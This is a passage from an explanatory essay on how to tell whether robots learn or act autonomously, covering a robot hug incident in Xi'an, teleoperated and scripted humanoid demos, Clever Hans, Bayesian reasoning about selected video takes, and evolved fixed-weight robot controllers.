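| The hug was part of the script | It hugs at the same beat, even if nothing is there | The hug in the stored routine |
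| The script ran in the wrong position | The arms always move the same way, and contact depends on where the robot and dummy stand | Arm movements that match rehearsal, with the wrong heading or position |
| Interference disrupted control | It leaves the routine more often with drones nearby | Lost or damaged messages just before the turn |
| An operator steered it | It repeats the hug only on command | Commands to turn and grip |

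Awareness does not have its own row because the viewers' version of that explanation predicts nothing specific. A robot that had become aware might hug the dummy, ignore it or walk off the stage. The first row is the closest testable version, but even if it were true, an ordinary person-tracking program could be the cause.

The supplier's explanation, interference, needs evidence as much as the viewers' ideas do, even though it sounds more technical. In am730's *陝西校園表演機械人失控 突轉身熊抱女生惹疑慮*, some viewers ask why mere interference would make a robot interact with a person. The objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a lost command could leave a robot facing the wrong way just before a scripted arm movement. However, if the dance was stored on board and the robot balanced and steered by its own sensors, interference should have had little effect. The supplier would need to identify the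 signal the robot depended on and produce a log showing that it failed. It could also run the routine 20 times with drones flying and 20 times without, in random order and with nobody within reach. The supplier has an interest in the answer, since interference would put at least part of the cause outside its product.

None of the reports mentions such a log or trial. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, wrote that the drones "may have disrupted" the robot's signals. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has a summary labelled "AI generated" that gives signal interference as the cause without that qualification. A researcher who later counted robot accidents by cause could easily mistake the supplier's guess for a finding.

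Both the university and the company deny staging the hug, and they may well be telling the truth. Staging is still a possible explanation, because people do stage robot accidents. That summer a video seemed to show a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree going out of control and hitting people in China. An Indonesian marketing team admitted planning and filming the scene, according to 新浪网's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026).

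### Why onlookers supply a purpose

People readily see a mind behind movements that seem to respond to someone. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, participants exchanged glances with an on-screen partner and judged whether a human or a computer was controlling it. When they expected a cooperative partner, they tended to answer "human" if its gaze reacted to theirs. Whether the partner looked at the same thing they did mattered less. A second mental task did not change this, which suggests that the judgement takes little deliberate thought. The same tendency may have helped make Walter's tortoise look self-aware at the mirror. In Xi'an, the robot turned towards a person and closed its arms when it reached her, so viewers saw what looked like a response to her, whether or not the robot had detected her.

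What people have heard about a robot also affects how they respond to it. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* reviews an experiment by Stenzel and colleagues in which people sat beside a humanoid robot, and each responded to one kind of shape on a screen. People usually react faster when their shape appears on their own side. In a shared task, psychologists take this effect as a sign that a person is tracking the partner's actions. The effect appeared when the experimenters had introduced the robot as an intelligent, active agent, but not when they had introduced the same robot as a deterministic machine. Visitors to Magna had come to see "living robots", and a professor had told a journalist who wrote about Gaak that the robots were learning.

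In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) tested the effect of a single cue. Participants worked in pairs but sat apart, each next to an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The person and the robot each had a button to press in response to an assigned colour. Sometimes the other member of the pair controlled the robot's button presses remotely, and sometimes a program did. In Innovations Report's *Human-like features in robot behavior*, Ciardo explains that the team wrote the program by slightly varying an average human response profile. The program's reaction times fell within the human range but were not distributed like a human's.

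After 100 trials, the participants guessed whether a person or a program had been controlling the robot. When it was a person, they were right more often than chance. When it was the program, Wells's *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* reports that they were right 50% of the time, the same as chance, but Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that they were wrong more than half the time.

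By Wells's figure, people answered "human" for half of the programmed robots and more than half of the human-controlled ones, so their guesses were slightly better than chance. By the other figure, they answered "human" more than half the time in both cases, which a general tendency to give that answer could fully explain. Either way, irregular timing was enough to make a fixed program hard to recognise. The program had not changed with experience, and its designers had supplied the hesitations that made it seem human.

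*React to This (RTT)* (2025) proposes a broader test, in which people interact without words with a humanlike robot or virtual character for one minute and then judge whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled. An autonomous agent passes if most of them think a person was controlling it. This is a sensible way to measure how lifelike an agent seems, but it works only because people can be wrong about what is controlling the agent. For the same reason, a poll of people who had watched the Xi'an video would be weak evidence about the robot.

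### Morgan's canon and Clever Hans

Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a gate by accident. In 1894 he proposed what is now called Morgan's canon, the rule that an observer should not attribute an animal's act to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Under the same rule, an observer should not credit the robot Gaak with navigation if wandering and a slope could explain its escape.

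Morgan defended the canon by arguing that higher faculties had evolved from lower ones, so an animal might well have the lower without the higher. People often treat the canon as a preference for the simplest explanation, a defence Morgan rejected. He wrote that simplicity is no necessary criterion of truth, since divine creation is a simpler account of living things than evolution. "The dog worked it out" is likewise simpler than a history of chance successes spread over three weeks. Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty in question.

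The best-known case of this kind is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Its owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching it. In September 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran a long series of trials, which he described in *Clever Hans* (English translation, 1911).

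Pfungst compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer with how he did when the questioner didn't. In one series, somebody held up cards with numbers on them for the horse to tap out. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when he had not. Hans also did badly when large blinkers hid the questioner, so he needed to see somebody who knew the answer. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly when they wanted the tapping to start, and raised their heads by a tiny amount when it reached the right number. When he made these movements on purpose, Hans started and stopped tapping without having been asked anything.

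Keeping the questioner ignorant of the answer is an early example of blinding. Robot trials need blinding even when nobody is secretly operating the robot, because a person who hopes the trained version will win may set it down facing the gate or give it a few extra seconds. For Gaak, a second person could draw the order of the programs at random, and a beam across the exit could record the time.

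Hans is usually cited as a warning against believing too much, but many sceptics were also wrong. They suspected von Osten of signalling deliberately, which he was not doing. Pfungst's explanation deserved belief because it had passed tests it could have failed, including the last, in which he produced the behaviour himself.

Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, find the same problem on both sides of current disputes about animals. Scrub jays that have hidden food while another bird was watching will later move it. One group of researchers took this as a sign that the jays understand what the other bird can see. Another replied that the jays have merely learned to move food after being watched. Abdai and Miklósi object that the first group did not show how such an understanding could arise from the birds' experience. They add that the second group had no experimental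 evidence of the learning process it proposed, and did not show that such learning could never lead to an understanding of what others see.

Abdai and Miklósi discuss the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's advice for such disputes, which is to state both hypotheses clearly, design experiments in which they predict different results, and follow an inconclusive experiment with a better one. They doubt that this will be enough, partly because it is hard to design a test of an animal's understanding that excludes every alternative. They suggest building artificial agents whose workings researchers know and comparing those with animals. Robots have practical advantages here, since an engineer who has kept the old files can return a robot to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a jay's brain.

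*'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid* (2002), posted on the blog lemonodor the day newspapers carried Gaak's story, answered the phrase about robots that think for themselves with "Uh huh" and treated the escape as a kind of surprise common in software. The blogger may have been right, but had no more evidence than the headline writer who announced that a robot had learned to escape. If the arena had nothing to do with the escape, the March programs should have got out of that paddock about as often as the June ones.

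## Humanoid robot videos: hidden operators, replayed motion and selected takes

Most of what people see of humanoid robots comes from videos and stage shows that companies prepare, unlike Gaak's escape and the hug in Xi'an, which nobody planned to show the public. Somebody at the company knows how the robot's movements were produced, but viewers know only what the company has filmed and disclosed.

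### A steel calf

On 5 November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot called IRON in Guangzhou. *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (newmobility.news, 2025) reports that IRON moved so much like a person that people in the audience murmured that it was a woman in a suit. Within a day, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, had staff cut the robot open. According to Oddity Central's *Robotics Company Cuts Open Its Humanoid Robot on Stage*, they used scissors to cut through the white skin over the left calf and the elastic fibres beneath it, exposing a metal skeleton. The robot then walked off the stage. He Xiaopeng called the film of this a "one-shot, unedited video".

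Cutting open IRON's calf was good evidence that there was no woman inside, but it didn't show how the robot's walk was produced. The calf would have been metal whether an operator steered IRON from the next room, the robot replayed a recorded walk, or a trained policy produced each step from sensor readings. Live Science credits the lifelike movement to XPeng's AI system, which turns camera input into movement without first translating it into words. That may be right, but the cut doesn't test it. Covering the cameras would be a better first test, since a walk that depends on vision should change and a recorded one should not.

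In February 2026 the robot maker Unitree released a clip of 50 humanoids performing kung fu at Beijing's Temple of Heaven. Ngo (2026), in *50 China's humanoid robots perform synchronized kung fu*, notes that the clip was labelled "live-action, not AI-generated". If true, the label rules out computer-generated footage, but it doesn't show how the robots were controlled.

### Neo and the person in the headset

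1X Technologies began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 household robot, on 28 October 2025. In the company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) wrote that Neo would do some things from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights. For a chore Neo did not know, the owner could book a "1X Expert" to guide it.

The launch film showed much more, including folding clothes and washing dishes. According to the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, cited in The Jerusalem Post, Neo did only two of the tasks entirely by itself, opening a door for guests and taking away a plastic cup. A person partly or fully controlled the others. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a newsletter essay that is otherwise enthusiastic about Neo, also says that operators controlled the robot in large parts of the launch videos,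 and that many people felt betrayed.

The Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern tried Neo for an article quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Neo took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher, and a person in a virtual reality headset controlled it throughout. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, confirms that Neo did none of the tasks autonomously. The test showed that Neo's hands and arms can fold a shirt when a person directs them, but it gave no evidence that Neo could work out how to fold one.

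1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, argues that recordings of operated robots will serve to train autonomous ones. Daring Fireball calls this a scam and doubts that useful autonomy will follow. It is hard to judge from outside whether it will, but operators commonly record training demonstrations, hundreds of them for one task, according to a roboticist in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The same operator may therefore record training data one day and control a robot for a film the next. A viewer can't tell whether a robot was operated during a film just from knowing that the company employs operators.

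According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the light rings where Neo's ears would be change colour to show that an expert is connected. The headlamp on Walter's tortoises had a similar purpose. The rings help only viewers who can see them, know what the colours mean and trust the company to have left them working.

Without such a signal, people look for clues in the movement. *Inside the Robot Mind*, another newsletter essay, suggests that an autonomous robot moves deliberately, pauses to re-estimate and sometimes backs off and tries again. These clues are weak, because an operator struggling with a shirt also pauses and tries again, and Ciardo and colleagues wrote human-like irregularity into a fixed program.

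The same essay mentions a more telling case, a video from Miami in which Tesla's robot Optimus seemed to take off an invisible headset as it collapsed. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that the operator had apparently disconnected. A live operator is the obvious explanation, since the robot wears no headset. It is also possible, though unlikely, that a policy had copied the gesture from training demonstrations that ended with an operator taking the headset off. Checking the connection log would settle whether an operator was controlling the robot.

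### Kung fu from recorded movements

Unitree's best-known performance came on 16 February 2026, at the Spring Festival Gala on Chinese state television. Its robots vaulted tables, swung nunchaku, did backflips and sparred with human performers, including children. Unitree's press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026) called this the world's first "fully autonomous" martial arts performance by a group of humanoid robots. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves during Lunar New Year* repeated the phrase without explaining what it covered. *Inside the Robot Mind* accepts it only in the sense that no human was controlling the robots while they replayed recorded kung fu, and a robot can replay a recording without being able to adapt.

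The recordings come from motion capture, in which sensors track a human expert's body. A robot cannot copy these movements directly, because its limbs have different proportions and its motors have limits. heise online's *Everybody was Kung Fu Fighting* explains that the motion data Unitree uses for training accounts for how far and how fast the robot's joints can move. A simulated copy of the robot then practises following the recording, and reinforcement learning refines the policy until the real robot can do the movement without falling over. *KungfuBot*, a research paper on the same problem, adds a training procedure that adjusts how much error it tolerates according to how closely the policy is currently following the recording.

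According to CGTN (2026), Unitree's engineers put the gala's launched somersault through hundreds of millions of simulated tests before tuning it on real robots. The robots had therefore learned in advance how to perform the movements, but a script set which movements they performed and in what order. No published account suggests that they were still learning on stage.

The robots followed a script but used feedback to correct their positions. Hundreds of times a second, Unitree's system combined readings from each robot's own body with laser range measurements to work out where the robot was. In *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*, the company's founder, Wang Xingxing, told Cheng that intense movements made each of the 24 smaller robots drift slightly, and that the positioning system returned them to their planned positions.

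A robot can vault a table without sensing it, by tracking its own position on the stage and jumping at a stored point, as long as the table is in its planned place. So the table vaults do not prove CGTN's claim that the robots could quickly judge their position relative to obstacles. Moving the table 30 centimetres without updating the control system would test whether the robots were sensing it. The published accounts mention no such trial.

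One robot fell during the show and got up again, which a viewer could have taken for an accident followed by an impressive recovery. Wang said the fall was part of the story, because drunken boxing has a feeling of almost falling. The explanation is plausible, and the stored choreography would confirm it.

Wang also acknowledged that although a robot can work well in a place engineers have programmed it for, Unitree can't write a separate program for every home.

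### What to ask about a video

Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, from June 2026, collects advice from robotics researchers. Dipam Patel of Purdue University suggests doubting that a robot is autonomous unless the company or a research paper explicitly says so. Patel would also ask whether the robot is in a new environment or the one it trained in, and how fast the video is playing. A clip played at four times normal speed can make a very slow robot seem to keep up with a person.

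Roboticists have long wanted better labels. An older post on the robotics blog Hizook criticises a film of an early household robot, the PR1, for not disclosing that a person operated it throughout. The post also discusses videos of small flying robots that relied on external cameras to track their position. It suggests that a mark in the corner of the picture could have disclosed this to viewers.

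The table adds two questions, about the footage and about missing attempts, and sets out how far a reassuring answer gets a viewer.

| Question | Reassuring answer | What it excludes, if true | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it real footage? | Yes, live action | A computer-generated film | Every explanation of how the robot moved |
| Was anyone controlling the robot? | No, at no point in the film | Teleoperation | A script, a hard-wired response, a trained policy |
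| Are the place and objects new to it? | Yes, and an outsider chose them | A script that depends on one layout | An operator, or a fixed policy with broad training |
| What is the playback speed? | Normal speed throughout | Slowness that editing conceals | Every explanation of how the robot moved |
| Are all its sensors on board? | Yes | Guidance from cameras in the room | An operator, a script, a trained policy |
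| How many attempts are missing? | None, and the film is uncut | Selection of the best take | Every explanation of how the robot moved |

Ruling out hidden operators, replayed motion and selected takes would not show whether a robot is learning on the spot or running a policy trained earlier. Telling these apart still takes repeated trials and a memory reset.

The questions do help in judging what robots can do without human control. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, assessed this in February 2026, looking at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a skill carries over to new places and objects. It excluded most industrial robots in use, because these follow scripts or human operators. Autonomous robots were already delivering food in several cities and picking varied items in warehouses. Most other manual tasks were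 still at the laboratory stage, and Neo's plant watering did not appear to be autonomous.

The better evidence came from long or repeated runs. The company Figure released an uncut hour-long video of a humanoid sorting parcels, with about 95% success. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success and no human intervention. Another company, Physical Intelligence, reported 95% success for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Its robot also folded 50 new items in an unfamiliar home. The result from the unfamiliar home is the most informative about transfer, which Rivière and Denain found that companies rarely demonstrated.

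They also noticed that a robot filmed unlocking a door turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggested that it had trained on that particular lock. Mounting the lock at a different angle would have been a simple way to test this.

### What one performance is worth

Suppose a video shows a household robot picking up a cup and carrying it smoothly to the sink. A viewer considers only two explanations, that the robot learned the task from its own experience or that it is replaying a script. Before watching, the viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot learned the task.

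A script in a carefully arranged room works nearly every time, so the viewer expects a performance this smooth from 90% of scripted robots. Learners are less polished and would manage it only 60% of the time. Bayes' rule weights each explanation's starting probability by how strongly it predicted what happened:

probability of learning = (0.20 × 0.6) / (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 14%

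After the film, the probability that the robot learned falls from 20% to about 14%, because a scripted robot would have been more likely to perform this well. This surprises people who treat a good performance as evidence of learning.

Now an experimenter moves the cup to a new place and lets the robot try repeatedly. The robot passes if its later attempts are clearly better than its early ones. Suppose that a learner passes half the time, because it may not improve enough in the time allowed, and a script passes 2% of the time by luck. If the robot passes:

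probability of learning = (0.143 × 0.5) / (0.143 × 0.5 + 0.857 × 0.02) ≈ 81%

If the robot fails, the probability that it is a learner falls to about 8%. Half of all learners fail the test, but a pass is 25 times as likely from a learner as from a script. The film's ratio was only two to three, and it favoured a script.

All of these inputs are invented, and another viewer could reasonably start with a different probability. Someone who started at 50% would drop to 40% after watching the film, then rise to about 94% if the robot passed the test. The two viewers disagree much less after the test than before it.

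The calculation also assumes that nobody is operating the robot, and Neo's launch shows why that matters. Suppose the viewer starts with probabilities of 20% for learning, 50% for a script and 30% for an operator. Suppose also, for simplicity, that an operator is exactly as likely as a learner to produce the smooth performance and to pass the test, since people also improve with practice. After the film and a pass, an operator is the most likely explanation at 57%, followed by learning at 38% and a script at 6%. More passes would not change the balance between operator and learning, because a pass is equally likely under both, but cutting the radio link would.

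### Selected takes and unbroken runs

So far the viewer has treated the film as the robot's only attempt. As heise online points out, robotics companies usually show something in public only when it has worked. If a policy succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one good take in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A policy that works only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one good take in 60, which is two hours of filming if each take lasts two minutes. A more realistic example is Physical Intelligence's robots, which averaged a success rate of around 52% on a set of difficult household challenges, according to Rivière and Denain. At that rate, four attempts give a 95% chance of a good take.

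Selecting the best take also changes the Bayesian calculation. If the film of the cup is the best of four takes, a robot that learned the task would produce a smooth one about 97% of the time, and a scripted robot almost always would. Because the company could have made the film under either explanation, it barely changes the probability that the robot learned the task, which stays just under 20%.

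A company has less freedom to pick takes in a stage show, but it can still choose what its robots attempt. Wang said Unitree's robots learned to replicate martial arts techniques from around the world, and that the team then selected dozens of the best movements for the gala. Viewers did not see the movements the team left out.

Even when a company hides nothing, a short run of successes is compatible with a rather unreliable robot. Statisticians express this with a lower confidence bound. If a robot succeeds in all of *n* independent attempts, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true success rate is

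0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

A robot whose true success rate was below this bound would have less than a 5% chance of such an unbroken run. One success in one attempt gives a bound of 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts give a bound of 74%, so the robot could still fail a quarter of the time. Reaching a bound of 95% takes 59 successes in 59 attempts. For warehouse picking, Rivière and Denain set the standard at more than 99% reliability, and a bound of 99% requires 299 successes in a row.

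DYNA's 99.4% success rate over 850 napkins means about five failures, and the corresponding lower bound is roughly 98.8%. That figure applies only to napkins under the conditions of that run. If every attempt used the same table, lighting and type of cloth, the run provides little information about how the robot would perform at a different table or with a shirt.

These bounds also depend on counting every attempt and deciding in advance when to stop. A company that leaves out the failures can report ten successes in ten attempts for almost any robot.

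### What a single success can prove

One uncut success does prove that a task is possible. The roboticist in Scientific American had set humanoid robots a series of challenges and expected that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with vision alone. Their average success rate was only 52%, but their successes showed that the tasks could be done without a sense of force, and the roboticist admitted to having "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

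According to Understanding AI (2026), a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20. The run proves that a robot's legs and motors can go that fast, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program was steering.

A single act can be strong evidence of learning if it would be very unlikely without learning. Suppose an engineer freezes a robot's program and switches off its radio link. A random number generator then picks a four-digit door code, and the robot watches somebody enter it once. Someone carries the robot out of the room and back, and it types the right code on its first attempt. A script could not contain the code, no operator could send it, and a guess would be right only once in 10,000 times. If a robot that learns would succeed 60% of the time, a viewer who first thought learning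 1% likely should now think it about 98% likely. The experiment would strongly suggest that the robot learned the code by watching, but it would not show where the robot stored it.

A robot replaying a recorded backflip would be expected to perform one, so the difficulty of the move is not evidence that the robot learned it rather than followed a script. The difficulty only makes it unlikely that an untrained machine did it by accident.

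Unseen attempts can also easily undermine the evidence from the door code. If the robot had made 10,000 random guesses off camera, the chance that at least one was right would be 63%. A viewer who learned that the film showed the one success from a session of that length should lower the probability that the robot had learned back to below 2%.

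## Evolved robots that learned without changing their weights

A robot that watches somebody enter a door code and types it later must have stored the code, either by changing its network's weights or only in the network's activity. From the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics built robots, most of them simulated, with fixed weights, so they could store information only in their network's activity. Some of these robots searched a maze for a reward and afterwards went straight to it. Researchers disagreed about whether this was learning or only memory.

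### How evolution produces a controller

Artificial evolution starts with a population of random controllers, each encoded as a string of bits or numbers. A program turns each string into a neural network, lets the network drive a robot and scores the robot's performance. It then copies the highest-scoring strings, exchanges sections between some of the copies, makes small random changes and tests the new generation. The experimenter chooses how to score the robots but never sets the network's weights by hand.

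In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, Blynel used this method on a maze task with a population of 200 strings. Each string had 390 bits, which encoded 66 connection weights plus a bias and a time constant for each of six neurons. In each of 200 generations, the best 40 strings produced five copies each. The weights changed only between generations, so each robot's weights stayed fixed during its lifetime.

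The choice of score matters because evolution can favour any behaviour that scores well enough. In a simpler task, Blynel put the reward at the left or right end of a corridor. Evolution produced robots that collected the reward at only one end unless the score penalised uneven success between the two ends.

### How activity can hold a memory

These robots used continuous-time recurrent neural networks. In a recurrent network, the output of the neurons feeds back into the network, so earlier activity can influence later activity. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, give the equation for each neuron *i*:

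*τ<sub>i</sub>* · d*y<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = −*y<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>ji</sub>* σ(*y<sub>j</sub>* + *θ<sub>j</sub>*) + *s<sub>i</sub>S*(*t*) + *r<sub>i</sub>R*(*t*)

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the neuron's state and d*y<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* is its rate of change. The term −*y<sub>i</sub>* pulls the state back towards zero, and the time constant *τ<sub>i</sub>* sets how slowly the neuron responds. The sum adds up the input from every neuron *j*, including *i* itself, where *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i* and *θ<sub>j</sub>* is a bias that makes *j* easier or harder to activate. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns a state into an output between 0 and 1. The last two terms are sensor readings, a smell *S* and a reward signal *R*, multiplied by their weights *s<sub>i</sub>* and *r<sub>i</sub>*. Evolution sets *τ*, *w*, *θ*, *s* and *r*.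 While the robot runs, these stay fixed and only the neurons' states and the sensor readings change.

A single neuron without feedback cannot store information for long. The longest time constant that Blynel allowed in the maze was 50 time steps, so over a trial of 180 steps such a neuron would lose about 97% of its initial state. Feedback can prevent this loss. For example, a neuron that excites itself with a weight of 10 and has a bias of −5 can rest at a state of about 0.07 or about 9.93 when it has no outside input. A brief input that pushes the state from the lower value past 5 moves it to the upper value, where it stays after the input ends. Each resting state is called an attractor, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its basin of attraction. Two attractors are enough to store whether a reward was on the left or the right.

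### Sequences, landmarks and mazes

In 1994 Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer evolved networks of this kind to produce and learn short sequences of bits. The reward signal was an ordinary input that switched between zero and one. Yamauchi and Beer found that this signal steered the network's activity onto different paths, which produced different sequences, according to Blynel and Floreano's *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*. Yamauchi and Beer compared the task to a rat's series of left and right turns in a maze, but the experiment involved no maze or robot body.

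Yamauchi and Beer also tried a landmark task, in which a simulated robot had to approach a light in some environments and avoid it in others, depending on where the reward was. According to Tuci, Harvey and Quinn in *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks*, Yamauchi and Beer failed to evolve a single network that could do this, so they chose a division into modules themselves, evolved the separate modules, and gave the robot a hard-wired reward signal. It is therefore unclear how much of the learning came from evolution and how much from the designers.

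In *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003) evolved a single network with fixed weights that combined reflex-like and learned behaviour on a version of the landmark task. The network had no hand-designed modules and no separate reward signal. Blynel points out that the scoring was very complex and specific to the task, so the designers may still have supplied some of the solution through it.

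Blynel preferred simple scores and shaped the task instead. A simulated Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, was placed in a T-shaped maze with a reward zone in one arm. The robot could detect the zone only from directly above it. Each controller went through four series of five trials, with the reward on the left in two series and on the right in the other two. The first trial of a series gave the robot 360 time steps, enough to explore both arms. Later trials lasted 180 steps, and a robot that touched a "poison" patch in the wrong arm died. Blynel reset the network's internal state between series but kept it between trials.

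A robot scored one point for each trial that it ended in the reward zone. In six of ten evolutionary runs, the best robots scored the maximum of 20, and in the other four they scored about 16. For comparison, a robot that always turned right first, and tried the left arm only when it had time, would score 12, with ten points from trials where the reward was on the right and two from the long first trials where the reward was on the left.

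One of the successful controllers turned right by default. When the reward was on the right, the robot reached it directly in all five trials. A fixed habit would produce the same result, so these trials are not evidence of learning. The robot showed a change in behaviour only when the reward was on the left. It explored until it found the reward zone, then turned left in each of the four remaining trials.

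Blynel then looked for the memory. At the end of the first trial, the state of one hidden neuron, H2, was −1.27 if the reward had been on the left and 2.11 if it had been on the right. To test whether this difference affected which way the robot turned, Blynel started the robot 51 times with every other neuron at zero and H2 at a different value, from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. The robot turned left whenever H2 started below −0.3 and right whenever it started above −0.1. Setting H2 was therefore enough to make the robot turn left, even though it had never found a reward there.

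This is a form of state replacement, and it shows that H2 controls the choice of arm, but not what H2 records. Because the robot tried the right arm first, it reached rewards on the right early and rewards on the left late. A low value could therefore mean "late" instead of "left", and either memory would have worked in this maze. Delaying the robot on its way to a reward on the right would help to distinguish these possibilities. Blynel and Floreano later extended the work to a double T-maze and tried the simple maze with a real robot in *Exploring the T-Maze* (2003).

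### Fixed and changing weights compared

*Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2003) compared plastic networks, whose weights change while the robot runs, with fixed networks on a foraging task. A simulated robot entered a field with eight items that were either all food or all poison. It could find out which only by eating one, after which it briefly received a "pleasure" or "pain" signal. If it received the pain signal, it had to stop eating.

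All five evolutionary runs with fixed weights solved the task within 350 generations. Three of the five runs with plastic weights solved it within 500. This is good evidence that the task did not require weight changes, but weak evidence that fixed networks are more reliable. If both types were equally likely to succeed, eight successes would still split five to three, in favour of either type, 44% of the time.

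The fixed networks' solution was also less like learning than you might infer from their score. In a typical fixed network, the neuron for turning left kept itself active through its own feedback. A pain signal switched it off for a while, which made the robot spin until it faced away from the food, then dash to a wall. When Stanley and colleagues disabled all the hidden neurons, the robot still did this, though less accurately. The plastic networks failed without their hidden neurons, and in one of them, 16 connections changed in opposite directions depending on whether the robot had encountered food or poison.

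A robot stuck against a wall eats no more poison, even if its network has lost all trace of the pain. Testing whether any trace remains would require putting the robot back in front of the food without resetting its network. If it started eating again, its position rather than a memory had been stopping it. Stanley and colleagues reset the networks before every trial, so their scores do not show whether anything would have carried over to a new attempt.

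Blynel and Floreano found that plastic networks coped better than fixed ones when conditions changed after evolution. Their robots had to switch on a light by driving over one patch of floor, then wait on another patch beneath the light. Both types of network evolved to do this in an arena with white walls. With grey walls, which the proximity sensors detect less strongly, the fixed networks completed the sequence in only a third of trials, and with black walls in one out of 20. The plastic networks took longer but could still complete it. They also worked on a real Khepera robot, where the fixed networks failed.

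The plastic networks had extra connections among their sensory neurons, which may have given them an advantage in the comparison. Both types coped about equally well when Blynel and Floreano moved the light and its switch to new places. The fixed networks did better on the corridor task, which required the robot to remember where the reward was. Only one of ten runs with plastic weights produced a robot that solved that task reliably.

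### Three neurons and two kinds of food

Phattanasri and colleagues made the most thorough study of fixed-weight learning. Their simulated agent could only open or close its mouth. It met two foods with different smells. Only the first was edible in environment A, and only the second in environment B. The agent could not sense which environment it was in.

Each trial began with a smell that lasted ten time units. The program then removed the smell and spent ten units checking whether the mouth was open or closed. After a delay of eight to ten units, the agent received a positive or negative signal for another ten, and the next trial began 16 to 24 units later. The environment could switch partway through a sequence without warning. A mistake on the first trial after a switch was unavoidable, so that trial did not count towards the score.

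The team worked out in advance how well simpler strategies could do. On random sequences, an agent that always opens its mouth is right half the time, as is one that always eats the same food. An agent that ignores smell, repeating rewarded actions and changing punished ones, gets no more than 50%. Only an agent that combines smell, action and outcome can reach 100%. After one bad experience with the first food, it must also change its response to the second food, which it has not yet tried in the new environment.

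Eight of ten evolutionary runs with three-neuron circuits succeeded. The best circuit scored 99.97% in 500 tests, each covering every possible ten-trial sequence of smells with one switch of environment. It also handled some sequences of up to 50 trials and delays longer or shorter than those used during evolution.

When the circuit received no input, it had two attractors. Its activity stayed in the basin of one attractor in environment A and in the basin of the other in environment B. The same smell therefore acted on a different starting state in each environment and led to a different mouth movement. When the environment changed, the negative signal after the first mistake pushed the activity into the other basin, where it stayed for the next trial.

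Plastic weights made the task harder to solve. All the plastic runs with four or five neurons failed, and only two of the 15 with six neurons succeeded, compared with eight of 12 for fixed networks of the same size. If the two types were equally likely to succeed, a difference at least this large in favour of the fixed networks would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. In the successful plastic circuits, the weights changed as quickly as the neurons' activity and behaved like additional neurons. When the team forced the weights to change more slowly, the best circuit could adjust when the environment switched once, but not when it switched back.

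### Learning or only memory?

Nolfi and Floreano reserve the word "learning" for weight changes, so by their usage a fixed-weight robot that finds its way back to a reward has only a memory. Phattanasri and colleagues hold that learning is primarily a matter of behaviour. In their view, an animal or robot has learned if it gets better at a task because of its interactions with its environment, and how it did so is a separate question for experiment.

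Both sides of this dispute agree that the robots' weights did not change and agree on what the robots did, so pointing to the fixed weights cannot settle it. A mechanistic definition of learning requires weight change, so it rules out learning here only because of how the word is defined, whether or not experience caused the improvement. By a behavioural definition, the robots learned if experience caused the improvement, and the fixed weights are not evidence either way.

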